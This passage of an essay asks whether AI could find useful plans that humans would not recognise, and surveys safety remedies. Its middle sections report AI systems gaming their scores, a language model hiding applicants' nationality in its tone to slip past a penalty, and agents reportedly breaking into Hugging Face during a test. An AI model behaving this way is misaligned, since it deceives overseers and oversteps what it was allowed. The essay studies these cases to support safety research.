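His example is somebody in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water through the rooms, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them. In an air conditioner, a liquid evaporates inside an indoor coil and absorbs heat from the room. An electric motor drives a compressor that squeezes the vapour, which makes it hotter than the air outside. The vapour gives off its heat outdoors and turns back into liquid, which cools as it expands through a narrow valve on its way back indoors. Someone who didn't know that compressing a gas heats it, or that electricity can turn a motor,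 would have no reason to expect this to work. They might even reject the design because part of the machine gets hot.

There are therefore two conclusions to separate. The weak one is that a general AI would propose good actions that are unthought-of, and the strong one is that some of them would be unrecognisable. The weak conclusion can hold in a field that is merely large. Everybody knows all the rules of chess, for instance, but nobody has examined all the plans. The strong conclusion needs another premise:

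5. Some of the best options work because of facts that people don't know, or consequences that they can't work out, and the system has found them.

History gives this premise some support. People in the 11th century could not have anticipated the 20th, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to know everything important. But the people who invented air conditioning had much the same brains as their 11th-century ancestors, plus the results of nine centuries of experiments and inventions, which nobody could have obtained by thinking alone.

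A general AI would need its own source of facts that people don't know. It might find some in existing data, as the X-ray models may have done, or by running new experiments. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on living things and societies happen in real time unless they can be simulated accurately, so a faster AI would often still have to wait for the results. It could work out the consequences of known facts much sooner, as the program that designed quantum-optics experiments did.

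### What the laws of nature rule out

We understand some fields well enough to rule out certain surprises. No agent, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with a chemical reaction, because chemical reactions leave atomic nuclei unchanged. Genewein and colleagues list other limits, including the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, and mathematical questions that no program can answer.

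These limits usually apply to results and leave the methods open. When it is 35°C outside, no machine keeping a room at 22°C can remove more than about 23 units of heat for each unit of work it uses. Ordinary air conditioners remove three or four. This limit holds for every possible design, including those nobody has thought of, but it doesn't specify the best design. Genewein and colleagues admit that the known limits don't easily settle concrete questions, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

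Some supposed limits also turn out to be false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did. The laws of thermodynamics have passed far more tests, so their failure would be much more surprising.

A limit on an AI's options may also cover less than people think. In an Arbital thought experiment, a program that can't win at noughts and crosses turns its own circuits into a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The rules still restrict its moves in the game, but the program is also part of the physical world, where it has many more options. This weakens any argument that a system is too confined to surprise anyone, though it doesn't show that a particular escape is possible.

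The absence of visitors from other stars is weak evidence that faster-than-light travel is impossible, since an older civilisation might otherwise have discovered it and reached Earth by now. But most plans that humans wouldn't recognise would not need to break the known laws of physics. The air conditioner, for example, only required understanding the laws of nature.

### Can people understand any explanation?

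The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that no mind could have ideas that people are inherently unable to understand. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch explains that a brain can, in principle, run any program that a computer can. Its only limits are speed and memory, and people can extend both with the same technology that an AI uses.

The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that aliens may understand things beyond quantum mechanics that humans never could, just as humans understand quantum mechanics and apes don't. Deutsch replies that any special hardware needed to understand such things would itself be a computer, so an artificial device could send the same signals to the rest of a person's brain and give them the missing ability.

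Patel doubts that people can expand their memory and speed so easily. He also cites a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults had the lowest level of literacy, and asks whether those adults could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch says they could, unless they have a brain defect, but they would have to want to learn and might first need to absorb a whole intellectual culture. He distinguishes what people could do in principle from what they will do. People who never learn what they need to understand a plan can't understand it, even if they could have learned.

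Other critics object that time and memory are finite even with help. A reader of Arbital's page on Vinge's principle suggests that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations on paper. But Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a minute, without breaks, would need about 190 years to reproduce one second of its work. Even then, the person might follow each step without understanding why the move was good. Deutsch could answer that a faster brain would solve both problems, but the experts who would have to judge a plan today don't have faster brains.

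Deutsch argues against the claim that some plans would remain incomprehensible after any amount of explanation. The air conditioner example supports him, since engineers now understand the machine. His argument is still compatible with both conclusions, because people today might not think of an option or recognise it even if they could later learn why it works.

### How much is left to chance?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study the effects of AI on society, raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that machines are far better than people at chess because it rewards fast calculation, which most real tasks don't. They think chance makes some errors unavoidable in many other fields, and that people already perform close to the limit this sets. They predict that AI will not meaningfully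 outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

A common measure of forecasting error, the *Brier score*, shows how such a limit works. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the average score is

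p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

A perfect forecaster makes the second term zero but can't remove the first. When the true probability is 70%, the best possible average is 0.21. Someone who forecasts 60% gets 0.22, so even a superhuman forecaster could improve on that person by only 0.01.

However, p depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose the event has a 90% chance of happening in three-quarters of cases and a 10% chance in the rest, which averages to 70%. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds of case apart will have an average error of only 0.09. The other 0.12 came from not knowing which kind of case it was. The limit therefore has to be found empirically, for example by checking whether AI forecasters stop improving when they reach the level of the best people.

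They were still below that level when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters on the website Metaculus outscored bots in all four quarterly tests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one gap could have been due to chance. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms.

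In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The developer of the winning bot spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered only about four months.

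Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity on the grounds that the superforecasters' scores come from a single round in 2024, when they worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but its point about teamwork matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams. The Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 scores becomes less reliable over time.

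Good Judgment adds that some AI systems may be copying market prices. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that none of the 527 human and AI forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten those prices. Market prices may be close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, or forecasters may just not have found better information yet.

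The 2026 results therefore show that AI can match leading human forecasters, but they don't yet refute the prediction that it won't go far beyond them. We would expect equal scores if both had reached a ceiling, but also if AI were about to overtake people. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the chance of AI going far beyond the best people at about 70%. It also makes three rough estimates of how good the best possible forecaster would be, by analogy with past improvements, including those in chess. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to events that later happened, this forecaster would have given them an average of between 54% and 62%.

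A system that recommends actions has to make conditional forecasts, which are harder. For example, it has to predict what would happen if a government passed a law and compare that with what would happen otherwise. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. A high place in the Metaculus Cup is therefore weak evidence that a system can choose good policies.

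None of these tests covers persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that participants in many persuasion experiments have nothing at stake, or are asked to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Winning online debates does not show that a language model can get someone to empty a bank account for no good reason.

A plan can be new even when its outcome depends partly on chance, but chance makes it harder to identify the better plans. If an ordinary plan succeeds 50% of the time and a new one 52%, researchers need about 10,000 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A chess program can play that many games quickly, whereas a country may hold one general election every four or five years. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore mainly weakens the premise that a general AI would search better than people, and only in fields where trials are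 scarce and nobody has a good simulator.

They also object to comparing AI with unaided people, because people have always extended their abilities with tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects what it describes as their view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts who work together for ten years using the technology of 2010. That group might never think of an idea that people with a newer AI would find in an afternoon.

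### Could people notice what they can't imagine?

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute takes the opposite view to Deutsch. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't conceive of a question, let alone understand the answers to human ones. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, asks whether there are likewise ideas as basic as questions and answers that human brains could never form.

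Wolpert gives several reasons to suspect that there are things humans cannot conceive of. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given people little more than the abilities they needed to survive. Human mathematics, like human language, consists entirely of finite strings of symbols, and it would be lucky if a tool that evolved for conversation could describe everything in the universe. Wolpert compares people who assume it can to an ant that can think only in scent trails and concludes that scent trails are enough to describe the world.

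Wolpert also offers a statistical argument, which he calls crude. If all n known cases have some property, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next case a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of having it too. Every other species lacks the abilities needed to understand reality fully, so with a billion species, the chance that humans are an exception is about one in a billion. But the same calculation would give the same odds against humans being able to do long division, which no other species can do. Humans are known to be an exception in the abilities that matter here, so other species are poor evidence about human limits.

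Wolpert suggests that some events people regard as random might be predictable to a more capable mind. If so, people might notice such a limit when an AI's forecasts kept improving after they had run out of explanations for its success. They could also ask intelligent machines whether there are things humans can't conceive of. They might not understand the details of the answer, but they could still observe the machines' successes, just as the 11th-century householder would feel the cold air.

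Such successes alone would not show whether people lacked an idea they could learn or an ability they could never have. People would have to try to learn the explanation to find out, and if they failed, the reason might only be bad teaching. Nothing AI has found in mathematics or physics so far appears to need a concept that humans could not understand, and neither the weak nor the strong conclusion requires such a concept to exist.

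### Which fields fit each conclusion?

In his slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limit on human performance: computation in chess, the nature of the task in writing, and missing knowledge in medical research. An AI with more computing power has the clearest advantage in chess. In medical research, it would usually have to gather the missing knowledge first.

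The weak conclusion is well supported for large closed games, but not for ones as small as noughts and crosses. Chess and Go players can list every legal move, so when they miss something, it is usually a plan or a way of judging positions. The strong conclusion has less support because the rules contain no unknown facts. Experts may misjudge a move at first, but they can play out the replies and see what it achieves.

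Mathematical results such as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture also support the weak conclusion. But mathematics is unlikely to provide examples of unrecognisable plans, because a complete proof contains every reason for believing its result. An expert who can follow all the steps therefore has to expect the result to hold. A proof too long for anyone to follow would be an exception.

The best evidence for the strong conclusion comes from engineering. A program can use known physical laws to test designs that nobody has built, while people often can't foresee how the parts will interact. This is why physicists could think a computer-designed experiment wouldn't work even though its parts were familiar. In the known cases, existing theory later explained the design, so the surprise came from consequences of that theory that people hadn't worked out. There is much less evidence of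 AI using physical laws that people don't know.

There are very probably effective medical treatments that humans would not recognise as treatments. Surgeons began using ether as an anaesthetic in the 1840s without knowing how it worked, and nobody could have predicted its effect from the biology of the time. But a general AI could not identify such a treatment from records of patients who never received it. It would need a reliable model of the body or new experiments, so the case for the strong conclusion depends on giving it one of these.

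Politics involves many options and many unknown facts about human behaviour. A general AI could easily propose a law that no legislator had considered. The weak conclusion also requires the law to be good, and the evidence for this is thinnest because governments can run few trials, chance affects the outcomes, and AI systems have not yet shown that they can forecast the effects of policies better than the best human forecasters.

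## How can a surprising plan go wrong, and what limits the harm?

A program that searches for plans keeps the ones that score highest on its objective, whether or not they are what people wanted. Designers can only forbid the bad plans they foresee, so a search that finds better plans than people would can also find worse ones. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns points for reducing visible clutter and could do so by hiding things in the wrong cupboards. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want.

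### Why more search can make the result worse

Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans for a project. Of these, 990 are ordinary, with a score and a true value of 50. Nine are good, with a score and a true value of 70. The last one exploits a flaw in the scoring, so it scores 100 but is worth nothing. A program draws plans at random, possibly drawing the same one twice, and picks the one with the highest score.

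| Plans drawn | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| 10 | 52.2 | 51.2 |
| 100 | 65.5 | 56.0 |
| 1,000 | 89.0 | 25.7 |

Up to 100 draws, the program gains more from the good plans than it loses to the worthless one. With 1,000 draws, it finds the worthless plan 63% of the time. The average score still rises, so someone who saw only the scores would think the plans were improving. This is worse than the optimizer's curse because the choice gets worse as well as the estimate.

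Language model developers face the same problem when they have a model write many answers and keep the one that a second model scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that following an imperfect score too closely lowers the real quality of the chosen answers, and proposes a way to tune how closely the selection follows the score. Because a scoring model may be accurate only for typical answers, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty that grows with the score's uncertainty. This penalty has the same drawback as the conservative methods for hospital records.

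### Flawed scores and loose rules

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts, 16 of which are new and come directly from the scientists involved. The rest come from interviews and publications, and the team sometimes contacted the researchers for more detail. Most of the accounts describe surprises that arose during other research, rather than staged tests of whether a model will misbehave. They show that reward hacking occurs in many kinds of system, but they can't show how often, because the team collected only surprising cases.

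Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the score itself is flawed, and the designers have to change what they reward. In the second, the score is reasonable but the environment has loopholes that the designers have to close.

The boat-racing game CoastRunners had a flawed scoring system. Players are supposed to finish ahead of the other boats, but they also get points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers trained a program to maximise points, and it found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the program scored about 20% more than human players on average.

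In a loosely constrained simulation of hide-and-seek, two teams of agents could move walls, boxes and ramps. One team earned points for hiding and the other for finding them. In an early version the playing area had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. After the researchers enclosed the area, the hiders learned to push ramps out through the new walls by hitting a corner at the right angle. The seekers learned to stand on a box and slide it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along when they weren't touching the ground.

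Better search can uncover loopholes that weaker programs missed. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, and used a language model's judgements of progress to guide its exploration. The agent stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mold that caused hallucinations, which made every monster change its appearance at random. When a monster next to it looked like the Oracle, the game's software recorded a success. This trick gave the agent an apparent success rate of 40%. Earlier programs had not found it, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored more thoroughly.

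One language model can also exploit another's weaknesses. A system called ACES used one model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle required, with the aim of collecting puzzles that covered every combination of skills. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed impressive skills above simple, unrelated code. The second model copied the lists into its labels, so the collection looked varied when it wasn't. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

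Models can behave like this without any training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models in simple grid worlds with a visible score and a hidden safety goal. The models got high visible scores but did worse on the hidden goal, and some of their apparently safe behaviour came from misunderstanding the task. According to the evaluator METR, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, apparently to find out how the scoring worked.

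### Wrong objectives, wrong predictions and side effects

Suppose a city asks a program to reduce the average wait at its bus stops. The program might close the quiet stops, because people who can no longer catch a bus aren't counted in the average. In that case, the objective is wrong. The prediction could also be wrong, if the plan relies on a traffic model in which buses cross a junction faster than they really can. Or the plan might shorten waits as predicted but have a side effect that nobody measured, such as sending buses past a hospital ward all night.

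CoastRunners is an example of a wrong objective, since the program got the points it was pursuing. Wrong predictions caused trouble in an experiment with the video game Doom. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one neural network to imitate the game, then trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside the imitation. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing and could even put out fireballs as they formed. This worked only because the agent's movements led to situations that the imitation predicted wrongly, so the strategy would fail in the real game.

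The clearest side effect in the collection comes from nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, in place. Researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to train a program to control the coils. The program kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had not thought possible. But it used coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to do this again because it might break the machine. The team retrained the program without those coils, and it still controlled the plasma.

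A side effect is also a kind of flaw in the objective, because a complete objective would have included the strain. But the three failures come to light in different ways. A real-world trial will often expose a wrong prediction quickly, but it will expose a wrong objective only if somebody looks at more than the score. A side effect may stay hidden until the machine breaks, unless somebody knows where to look. The physicists knew what those coils were for, but perhaps nobody will understand a completely new plan that well.

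The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) groups the remedies into more detailed scores, limits on how far training can change a model, and evaluators that change along with the model. Developers usually fix the score after they notice a problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that this works only if people can detect the bad behaviour. Two other proposals try to limit harm that nobody has detected.

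### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in a paper presented in 2016. *New paper* (2015) summarises it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked. A quantilizer starts with a *trusted distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible action, such as the probability that a person would choose it. It ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the best ones, which together make up a fraction q of the total probability. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

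Suppose people are equally likely to choose any of the 1,000 plans in the earlier example. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the ten plans with the highest scores, which are the nine good ones and the worthless one. The average true value of these ten is 63, compared with about 50 for a plan chosen at random from all 1,000 and zero for the plan with the highest score. But the quantilizer has a 10% chance of picking the worthless plan, compared with 0.1% for a random choice from all 1,000.

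That hundredfold increase is the largest possible when q is 0.01. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Because the quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the total probability and scales it up to 1, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If c(a) is the harm that action a causes, and is never below zero, we can multiply both sides by c(a) and add up all the actions:

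Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. If people choosing normally would cause a disaster once in a million choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one at most once in 10,000. The limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous or why, so it covers harm from wrong objectives, wrong predictions and side effects.

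The quantilizer has the highest expected score possible under its limit on each action's probability, because it raises the probability of the highest-scoring actions as far as the limit allows and never chooses the rest.

The proof fails if actions can also have unmeasured benefits, because these can offset harm in the average. Suppose half of people's usual actions do 100 units of unmeasured good and the other half do 100 units of unmeasured harm. The average net harm is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only harmful actions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that a weaker guarantee holds if the unmeasured benefits have an upper limit, and that no guarantee holds if both the benefits and the harms are unlimited.

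Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. In each task, the score didn't match what the designer wanted. The hopping robot, for example, scored points for leaning forward, so a program trained to maximise its score leaned over and fell. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

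All the quantilizers did better by the designer's standard than the programs that maximised the score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat simple imitation of all the demonstrations at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and at pinball, the only task where the mathematical guarantee applied. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations and copied them imperfectly, but it shows that the guarantee is a poor guide to performance.

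The guarantee also weakens when a quantilizer makes a series of choices. If it chooses each of five steps separately with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely as it would be under the trusted distribution. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing the whole five-step plan at once would keep the limit at a factor of ten, but the designers would then need a trusted distribution of whole plans.

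A distribution that deserves this trust can be hard to find. A language model that predicts what people would do is an obvious candidate, but it may mispredict rare actions. If people would take a dangerous action one time in a billion and the model assigns it a probability of one in a million, the real risk could be 1,000 times what the designers calculated.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a similar problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They examine a different method, commonly used on language models, which penalises a model for moving away from trusted behaviour. They prove that the penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when it is measured against only a prediction of trusted behaviour. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor has to assign some probability to many kinds of behaviour, so the penalty for bad behaviour may be small. They say systems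 at the time were too weak to show exactly this failure, but an experiment with a language model suggested that it could matter in practice.

Another objection to quantilizers is the computing power they need. To pick from the best 1% of a language model's answers, a developer must generate about 100. That selection provides less than seven bits by the measure Gowers uses for mathematical hints, and 20 bits would require about a million answers. A forum post, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argues that developers would do better to use the computing power for a larger model. A reply to the post says that quantilizers are meant for tasks where the model's usual answers are already safe and need only light filtering.

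A quantilizer also misses many original ideas. One that started from human play with q = 0.01 would choose a one-in-10,000 move such as Move 37 at most 1% of the time. If the trusted distribution gives an action no probability at all, the quantilizer will never propose it. Designers can't safely make an exception for promising new actions, because the harm from people's usual actions doesn't limit the harm an entirely new one could do.

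### Rewarding steps that a person approves of

*Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, takes a different approach. It lets a program try actions that people don't usually take, but it changes what the program learns from them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training makes an action more likely if it leads to a high total of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ is the reward at the next step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA replaces everything after r₁ with A, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

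r₁ + A

The program can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent *multi-step* reward hacking, where an early action makes a later one score well and neither would be enough by itself. The later reward no longer affects how the early action is trained, so training does not encourage the program to set up the hack.

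They first tested this with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on programming problems. The model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model rewarded tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. For example, if the task was to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides, the model could write ten tests where the right answer is yes, then a program that always returns yes. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned tricks like this. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards and wrote better programs, although the same rules set the rewards for each step. The researchers had told the model to start as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which makes the test less realistic.

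In the second test, the model had to rewrite invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one using only the rewritten version. Another model penalised any mention of nationality. In the training data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. Given two teachers with identical finances, it described the Welsh one favourably and the English one doubtfully. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance dropped sharply. With MONA, the model scored about as well as was possible without using nationality, and changing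 the nationality made little difference.

The model might have hidden what it was doing even without the penalty. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third test was a simple grid world where an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game as soon as it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box so they could push in both boxes and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. In the main version, the researchers used the behaviour they wanted to calculate the approval the agent received, which gave it much better guidance than a real overseer could.

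Approval has to be based on a prediction rather than on what happens. In another version of the loan test, the researchers based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model that read each rewritten application. The model being trained soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its rewrites, and nationality affected the decisions again. Even a panel of forecasters might cause this problem if they noticed the hidden signal and correctly predicted a high score without mentioning that the designers would object.

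MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. A model can write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, or it can flatter the person who approves its actions. Dharna and colleagues describe people judging through one camera whether a robot was holding an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Overseers therefore need to divide the work into steps small enough for them to judge. Farquhar and colleagues note that a MONA agent could also find a longer trick by accident, or pursue one because of goals it acquired elsewhere.

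In principle, MONA doesn't have to limit performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it finds the best possible strategy if the overseer's approval is perfect, and that it does at least as well as an expert if approval reflects how well that expert would do from each point onwards. But real overseers will undervalue some good actions. They say Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach with MONA, because people did not see where it led. In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the AI systems of the time, which could do only limited damage.

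Quantilizers and MONA would miss different discoveries in the imaginary bakery. A quantilizer could recommend opening the oven early, because apprentices occasionally do it, but a MONA overseer who had learned never to do it would probably refuse. A quantilizer based on bakers' habits would never suggest baking loaves in touching pairs, because nobody had thought of it, but a MONA overseer could work out why it might help and approve it. Neither method would likely produce the bread that keeps for a month, because no baker would try the recipe or expect it to work.

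## Can people understand and learn strategies that machines find?

A MONA overseer can approve a step only if they see why it might help, so the plans a MONA system learns depend on what its overseers understand. Go players who would have rejected Move 37 in 2015 might approve it now. Researchers have studied how people learn from machines using a laboratory game, records of professional Go games, and a study with four of the world's best chess players.

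### A strategy that outlasted the machines

The network experiment in which only one person out of 600 discovered the value of early losses also included groups that began with machine players. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) divided 1,155 people into 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs trained by reinforcement learning. The programs had practised on 1,000 networks, while the people in the same generation had practised on six.

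A player who always took the most attractive link could gain at most 200 points on each of the ten moves, or 2,000 in total. The best strategy was to lose 50 points three times and then gain 400 seven times, for a total of up to 2,650. A player who averaged more than 2,000 had therefore found or learned this strategy.

From the second generation on, players saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched the chosen player's moves, copied them and then tried the same network alone. Afterwards they had to solve new networks, so memorising a route would not have helped.

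In the second generation, 90% of players chose to learn from a machine. At least one person in each of the 15 groups then scored above 2,000 points, and in nine groups someone did so in every later generation. The other six groups had lost the strategy by the end. In the second generation, people in groups that had started with machines scored about 405 points more than people in human-only groups, and in the fifth they scored 229 more.

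Many could also put the strategy into words. Brinkmann and colleagues report that before watching anyone, 2.7% of the later players in these groups described accepting losses, and 39.8% did so afterwards. One participant who hadn't learned the strategy wrote that "picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all." So people had dismissed this strategy, since they could see the losing links but took paths with three losses less often than if they had chosen at random.

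Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery will change what people do only if people rarely find it on their own, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it is better than what they already do. In a computer simulation, good strategies died out when learners often failed to copy them, or when scores were too erratic to show who had done well.

If people learn only the strategies whose advantage they can see, they could miss many useful discoveries. A doctor with 50 patients a year could hardly notice a treatment that raised survival from 80% to 82%, because it would save about one more patient a year, while luck alone typically changes the number of survivors by about three.

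The researchers had to adjust the task so that its strategy would be hard to find but easy to learn. In pilot studies, people found simple strategies without help and couldn't learn ones that required long, exact sequences. The experiment therefore shows that some strategies meet both conditions, not that most of AI's discoveries do. This strategy may also have been easier to learn because it fits into one sentence and players received an exact score within minutes.

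Even under these conditions, groups of eight often forgot the strategy. The number of groups that still had it fell from 15 to nine over three handovers, which is equivalent to a 16% chance of losing it each time. At that rate, fewer than one in five of those nine groups would still have it after ten more handovers. Larger communities should forget less often, because more people can pass the strategy on.

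### How professional Go changed after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence from outside the laboratory. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. Each move scored 100 minus the winning chance it gave up, in percentage points, compared with KataGo's choice. For example, if KataGo's move would have left a 55% chance of winning and the player's move left 52%, the player's move scored 97.

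The average quality of Go players' moves hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to depart from previously recorded sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first move that departed from recorded sequences scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards the gap was about 0.1 points, because these new moves had improved by 1.1 points and the others by 0.6.

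Memorising KataGo's favourite moves would also raise a player's score on this measure, but Shin and colleagues found an improvement even among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose. By then almost every game is following a sequence that nobody has played before, so memorising whole sequences can't explain all of the improvement. Players may still have memorised local patterns that occur in many games.

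Comparing play before and after 2016 can't by itself show that AI caused the change. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) points to better evidence from a study of Go players. Those in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The paper also describes research in which younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

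Some of the change probably came from players copying AI moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, an earlier paper from Brinkmann's group, reports that over the past 300 years, human moves have increasingly matched the choices of a program like AlphaGo Zero. Agreement rose steeply after such a program became public in 2017.

AI's influence looks smaller when compared with four centuries of changes in openings. Beheim found that the mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level. No new families of openings appeared, whereas players in the early twentieth century had introduced many. This is compatible with the findings of Shin and colleagues, because Beheim mainly classifies openings by their first two moves, and players could have added many new variations to openings they already used.

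Players may also have begun to change how they play before AlphaGo. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depend on one another. When the dependence is strong, a single move can affect several fights. Professionals now play more games with strong dependence, as the best programs do. But the increase began after 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so it may have had causes other than AI.

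The same study found that human error rates rise steadily through the later middle game as fights accumulate, while a group of tournament programs keep low error rates. Professionals seem to have learned to enter complicated positions but not to play them as well as a program does.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players mostly had to work out for themselves what to learn from the programs. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's neural network for new chess ideas and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

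When the network evaluates a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A concept may correspond to a *direction* among these numbers, meaning a set of weights that gives a high total when the concept is present. For a known concept, such as a king in danger, researchers can find the weights from labelled examples. An unknown concept has no labels, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own search. They compared the line of play it preferred with worse lines it had examined, and looked for weights v that satisfied

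v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step. Here z⁺ is the list of numbers for a position in the preferred line, and z⁻ is the list for the matching position in a worse line. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results.

Suppose the preferred position gives the list (2, 9, 4) and the worse one gives (3, 1, 4). Putting all the weight on the second number separates them, with totals of 9 and 1. The real lists contained thousands of numbers, and the method favoured solutions that used only a few of them.

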